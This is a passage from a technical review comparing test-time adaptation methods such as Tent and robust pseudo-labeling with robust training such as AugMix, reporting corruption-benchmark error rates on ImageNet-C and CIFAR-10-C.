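| Robust pseudo-labeling | 48.9% |

Hard pseudo-labeling needed a confidence threshold to do this well, while robust pseudo-labeling worked best without one. Soft pseudo-labels barely improved on the new statistics alone, because the student starts as a copy of the teacher and sees the same image, so its prediction already matches the target. UDA avoids this by sharpening the target and having the network classify an altered copy of the image.

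Rusak and colleagues prove a related condition for a simplified model with two data points and a linear classifier. Let $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ be the temperatures that divide the teacher's and student's scores. Pseudo-labeling doesn't collapse into giving both classes equal probability if $\tau_s>\tau_t$. UDA's settings on CIFAR-10, 0.4 for the target and 1 for the prediction, meet this condition. Entropy minimization needs only $\tau_s>\tau_t/2$, so it is stable in this model with equal temperatures. The proof doesn't rule out the other kind of collapse, in which a network confidently gives every image the same label.

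The teacher worked best when it was updated most often. On the tuning corruptions, mCE was 54.0% with a fixed teacher, 49.7% with a teacher updated after each pass through the data, and 49.2% with one updated after every step. Sójka and colleagues found the opposite in long streams, where fixing the teacher prevented the worst failures. The runs here were short and each covered a single corruption, so errors had less time to build up.

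### One corruption at a time

On ImageNet-C, the team adapted a network to images with one corruption at one severity, then restarted from the source model for the next condition. The network could make several passes through each condition's 50,000 images without labels, and the team tested it on those same images.

The team chose the learning rate and the number of passes using the four tuning corruptions, then kept these settings for the 15 test corruptions. For the ordinary ResNet-50, robust pseudo-labeling used five passes and entropy minimization used one. More passes hurt entropy minimization, whose mCE on the tuning corruptions rose from 50.0% after one pass to 53.5% after five, while robust pseudo-labeling improved from 51.1% to 48.9%.

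Both losses can fail badly with the wrong learning rate. At ten times the best rate, entropy minimization raised the ResNet-50's mCE to 131.2% after five passes, almost twice the error without adaptation. After one pass of robust pseudo-labeling, Noisy Student's mCE was 21.4% at the best rate and 58.2% at ten times that rate. The labeled corrupted images used for tuning are therefore important to these results, although the adaptation itself uses no labels.

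### Robust training alone against adaptation alone

On CIFAR-10-C, a small Wide ResNet trained with AugMix had lower average error without adaptation than a much larger, ordinarily trained Wide ResNet had with it. The table gives error averaged over all corruption severities.

| Training | Parameters | No adaptation | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 million | 25.8% | 13.1% |
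| Ordinary | 36 million | 26.5% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary | 93 million | 24.2% | 11.2% |
| AugMix | 2.2 million | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| Domain adaptation (UDA-SS) | 93 million | 27.7% | 16.7% |
| Domain adaptation (DANN) | 93 million | 29.7% | 28.5% |

After adaptation, only the largest ordinary network, with 42 times as many parameters, matched the unadapted AugMix network. The 36-million-parameter network did better than AugMix on four of the 15 corruptions, most clearly on pixelation, where its adapted error was 11.1% and AugMix's unadapted error was 16.8%. On JPEG compression, AugMix had the lower error, at 11.9% compared with 18.9%.

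AugMix's advantage seems to come from the milder corruptions. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes*, tested the same two designs at severity 5. The AugMix network had 18.3% error without adaptation, and the 36-million-parameter network had 18.6% after Tent. Combined with the averages over all severities, these figures imply errors of about 9.4% and 11.9% at severities 1 to 4. Adaptation helps most when the stored statistics are badly wrong, which probably explains why Tent nearly matches AugMix under heavy corruption.

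A stronger method or a different network can also reverse the order at severity 5. Choi and colleagues' own method lets the layers most sensitive to colour changes and blur adapt fastest, and pulls each image's features toward the nearest class average from the training data. It lowered the ordinary network's error to 15.7%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 14.0% with Tent alone. On CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 with Tent had 39.5% error, compared with 46.8% for the unadapted AugMix network.

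On ImageNet-C, adaptation alone did slightly better than the strongest robust training in the comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 adapted with robust pseudo-labeling reached an mCE of 50.5%. Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters images with image-translation networks, reached 53.6%. AugMix reduces error much less on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, which may be why adaptation and robust training rank differently on the two tests.

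The result of this comparison can depend on the adaptation method. When Zhang and colleagues ran Tent in a single pass, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 54.4%, slightly worse than the robust network's 53.6%. Updating only the batch-norm statistics gave 61.6%. Neither robust training nor adaptation therefore has a clear general advantage on ImageNet-C.

Adaptation beat weaker forms of robust training by a wider margin. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 with Tent had a plain average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.7% for AugMix and 50.2% for adversarial noise training, which trains on noise chosen to mislead the network. Adding Stylized ImageNet to the noise training lowered its error to 47.4%. Tent did better than noise training on every type of corruption except noise, which noise training prepares a network for.

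### Adapting robust networks

Combining robust training with test-time adaptation gave lower error than either alone. On CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimization reduced the AugMix network's error from 11.2% to 8.5%. The next table gives mCE on ImageNet-C. The figures for new statistics come partly from *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020).

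| Network and training | No adaptation | New statistics | Robust pseudo-labeling | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 34% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 45.4% | 41.7% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 66.6% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 35% |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 51.7% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 22% |
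| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3% | – | 22.0% | 22% |

Networks that were better before adaptation gained fewer points from it, ranging from 26.2 for the ordinary ResNet-50 down to 6.3 for Noisy Student, partly because they had fewer errors left to correct. Adaptation removed about a third of the ordinary networks' mCE and a little over a fifth for each of the others. The table shows no sign that this fraction keeps falling as networks improve. Rusak and colleagues' copy of Noisy Student started at 28.9%, probably because they prepared the images slightly differently, so its true gain was nearer 7 points.

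The two approaches correct many of the same errors. For the ResNet-50s, robust training alone lowered mCE by 23.1 points and adaptation alone by 26.2. If these gains had added up, the combination would have reached an mCE of 27.4% instead of 41.7%. Robust training still helped after adaptation, with the robust ResNet-50's mCE 8.8 points lower than the ordinary one's. For ResNeXt-101, the advantage of robust training fell from 22.1 points before adaptation to 8.4 after it.

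The ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion images kept much less of its advantage, leading the ordinary ResNeXt-101 by 14.9 points before adaptation but only 2.3 points afterwards. A developer who can adapt to each corruption would therefore gain little on this test from collecting billions of extra images. Training can still matter more than adaptation, since Noisy Student's mCE of 28.3% without adaptation is lower than that of any of the smaller networks after adaptation. The model's size and training data both contributed to that result.

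Other adaptation methods also improve networks already trained for robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MEMO, which uses one image at a time, lowered the error of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 49.8%, and Tent lowered it to 43.5%. Mummadi and colleagues raised the average accuracy of the same kind of network from 58% to 68.6%. Choi and colleagues lowered the error of the AugMix network on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 from 18.3% to 10.4%.

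### Why the starting network changes the result

On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics account for most of the improvement from adaptation in an ordinary network, but very little of it in an AugMix network. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, new statistics reduced the ordinary 36-million-parameter network's error by 12.1 points, and entropy minimization reduced it by another 1.1. For the AugMix network, the reductions were 0.4 and 2.3 points. New statistics increased the AugMix network's error on ten of the 15 corruptions, including JPEG compression, where it rose from 11.9% to 14.0%. They helped most on pixelation, where error fell from 16.8% to 10.1%.

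AugMix probably keeps a network's features more stable under most corruptions, so the stored statistics remain nearly right. Statistics from a test batch are less precise, and that loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of correcting the stored ones, as in the tests on nearly clean images.

The pattern is different on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics lowered AugMix's mCE by 14.3 points, from 65.3% to 51.0%, almost as much as the 14.5-point drop for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial noise training had a lower mCE than AugMix before adaptation, at 63.4%, but a higher one afterward, at 53.6%. The best robust training method may therefore depend on whether the network will adapt at test time.

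*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) addresses the same issue in a benchmark of ten adaptation methods. It reports that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality and properties of the starting model, and that some augmentations that improve robustness can hurt later adaptation. AugMix's results with new statistics on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with the second finding, but its overall result isn't, because entropy minimization more than offset the harm.

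### Networks that gained little

New statistics did not help the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion images, whose mCE went from 51.7% to 51.8%. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics raised the mCE of a larger network of the same kind from 45.7% to 47.3%. They suggest that training on very large datasets may reduce the need for adaptation. The later study narrows that conclusion, because the smaller network could still learn a lot from the test images. Robust pseudo-labeling lowered its mCE by almost 11 points.

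The networks trained with domain adaptation also gained less from entropy minimization than an ordinary network with the same architecture. It reduced error by 13.0 points for the ordinary network, 11.0 for UDA-SS and only 1.2 for DANN. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the UDA-SS network had already fitted its weights to both clean and corrupted images, so small changes to the scales and shifts could improve it less.

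Poor training is at least as likely an explanation. The team didn't tune the UDA-SS network's settings, and its average clean accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary network. Its 27.7% error before adaptation was also much higher than the 16.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for UDA-SS, even though Wang's test used only the highest severity. DANN also gained less than UDA-SS in moving from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Entropy minimization lowered the error from 25.0% to 23.9% for DANN and from 28.7% to 21.8% for UDA-SS.

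The type of normalization made a larger difference. Before adaptation, a 1.5-million-parameter network had 18.6% error on CIFAR-10-C with group normalization and 25.8% with batch normalization. After adaptation, batch normalization was better, with 13.1% error compared with 18.0% at best for group normalization.

Vision transformers don't have batch normalization, but they can still adapt if more of their weights change. Rusak and colleagues took a small transformer trained with DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3, and kept training it on the corrupted images with the same loss. Its mCE fell from 62.3% to 51.8% when they changed only small affine layers, and to 43.5% when they changed all the weights. For ResNet-50, by contrast, changing only the scales and shifts worked better than changing all the weights.

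Adaptation can also fail when a network's initial error is very high. Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D from drawings, infographics and other images outside the usual corruption tests. Adaptation lowered Noisy Student's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised its error on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. A network that is very accurate on corrupted photographs can still produce pseudo-labels that are too poor to learn from on other images. However, the ordinary ResNet-50's error on infographics fell from 89.6% to 85.1%, so high initial error doesn't always lead to failure.

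### What makes the comparison unequal

The adapted networks had processed thousands of images with the exact corruption used in the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would classify the first image after conditions change.

Schneider and colleagues argue that benchmarks should report results both with and without adaptation, because real cameras often produce many images with the same corruption. They also tested adaptation with only eight images at a time, combining the statistics from those images with the stored ones. The ordinary ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 65.0%, which was most of the improvement it got from all 50,000 images. For the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, eight images lowered mCE from 53.6% to 48.4%. Estimating useful statistics therefore takes few images, though learning new scales and shifts takes more.

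Repeated passes may further improve adaptation, but their effect varies. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues measured 42.3% error when Tent updated the network before making its final predictions and 44.0% when it adapted and predicted in a single pass. On CIFAR-10-C, extra passes seem to matter little for entropy minimization. Guha Majumdar and Saha adapted the same 36-million-parameter network in one pass, and their results average 13.3% error over all severities, the same as Rusak and colleagues'.

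Other methods depend much more on repeated passes over the test data. TTT++, a form of test-time training, reduced a ResNet-50's error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.1% to 9.8% with many passes. When Choi and colleagues limited it to one pass, the error was 15.8%. A system in a car that must classify each frame as it arrives could have an error closer to 15.8%.

Robust training and test-time adaptation also require computation at different times. Training with AugMix on ImageNet took 180 passes through the labeled data, with three versions of every image, but users can then run the network without further training. Adapting an ordinary ResNet-50 to all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, with five passes each, requires processing about 19 million images, or roughly 14 times the size of ImageNet's training set. This is much less computation than AugMix training, but the user must adapt the network again for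 every new condition.

In one such setup, reported in *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025), training the source model took about 342 hours, while adapting it to the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions took between 9 and 54 minutes, depending on the method. Adaptation is therefore quick for anyone who already has a trained network. Anyone who doesn't must still train one first, and could make that training robust.

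Resetting the adapted networks for each corruption protects them from the errors that accumulate in long streams. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are unstable over longer periods. The 50.5% for an adapted ResNet-50 depends on a signal that marks each change of corruption, while the unadapted robust network reaches 53.6% without one.

### Clean accuracy and confidence

Robust training did not increase error on clean images in this comparison. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 23.3% clean error, slightly below the ordinary network's 23.9%.

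The effect of adaptation on clean-image accuracy depends on how badly corrupted the adaptation images were. Rusak and colleagues kept the learned scales and shifts but recomputed the statistics on clean images. Without any learning, the ordinary ResNet-50 had 74.2% accuracy under this procedure. After robust pseudo-labeling, it had 74.7% when the corruptions were mildest and 69.8% when they were most severe. Entropy minimization reduced accuracy slightly more, to 68.0%. Restoring the source model when the images are clean again would avoid this loss, provided the system can detect the change.

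Adaptation also made the ordinary network overconfident. Its expected calibration error on ImageNet-C rose from 2.3% to 10.6% on average, and from 2.9% to 18.7% at severity 5. The team didn't report whether robust training reduces this problem.

### Recent studies and the missing tests of UDA and FixMatch

Few of the most recent studies vary both training and adaptation on corrupted images, which limits what they add to this comparison. Guha Majumdar and Saha's 2026 study gives detailed results for three adaptation methods but uses only one ordinary network. Sójka and colleagues varied the quality of the source model by adding random noise to its weights. Weaker models mostly performed worse after adaptation, which is consistent with Rusak and colleagues' finding that robust networks keep an advantage. But this experiment can't show which training method best prepares a network for adaptation,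 because it damaged the weights instead of varying the training.

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) combines augmentation during training with test-time adaptation, on shifts other than the standard corruptions. Its adaptation method, TACT, uses augmented copies to find features that shouldn't affect the label and reduces their influence. On Camelyon17's hospital slides, TACT raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.3% even when the network had been trained with the same augmentations. On artistic versions of ImageNet objects, it raised the accuracy of a network trained with AutoAugment from 41.8% to 43.3%. These small gains suggest that an augmentation already used in training can still help at test time.

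None of these studies adapts a network trained with UDA or FixMatch. The closest substitute is Noisy Student, whose mCE fell by more than a fifth with adaptation. But its network was very large and was trained with every ImageNet label. Networks trained with UDA or FixMatch on few labels could be much less accurate on corrupted images, so adaptation would learn from worse predictions. A useful test would apply the same adaptation to networks trained with UDA, FixMatch and RandAugment alone.
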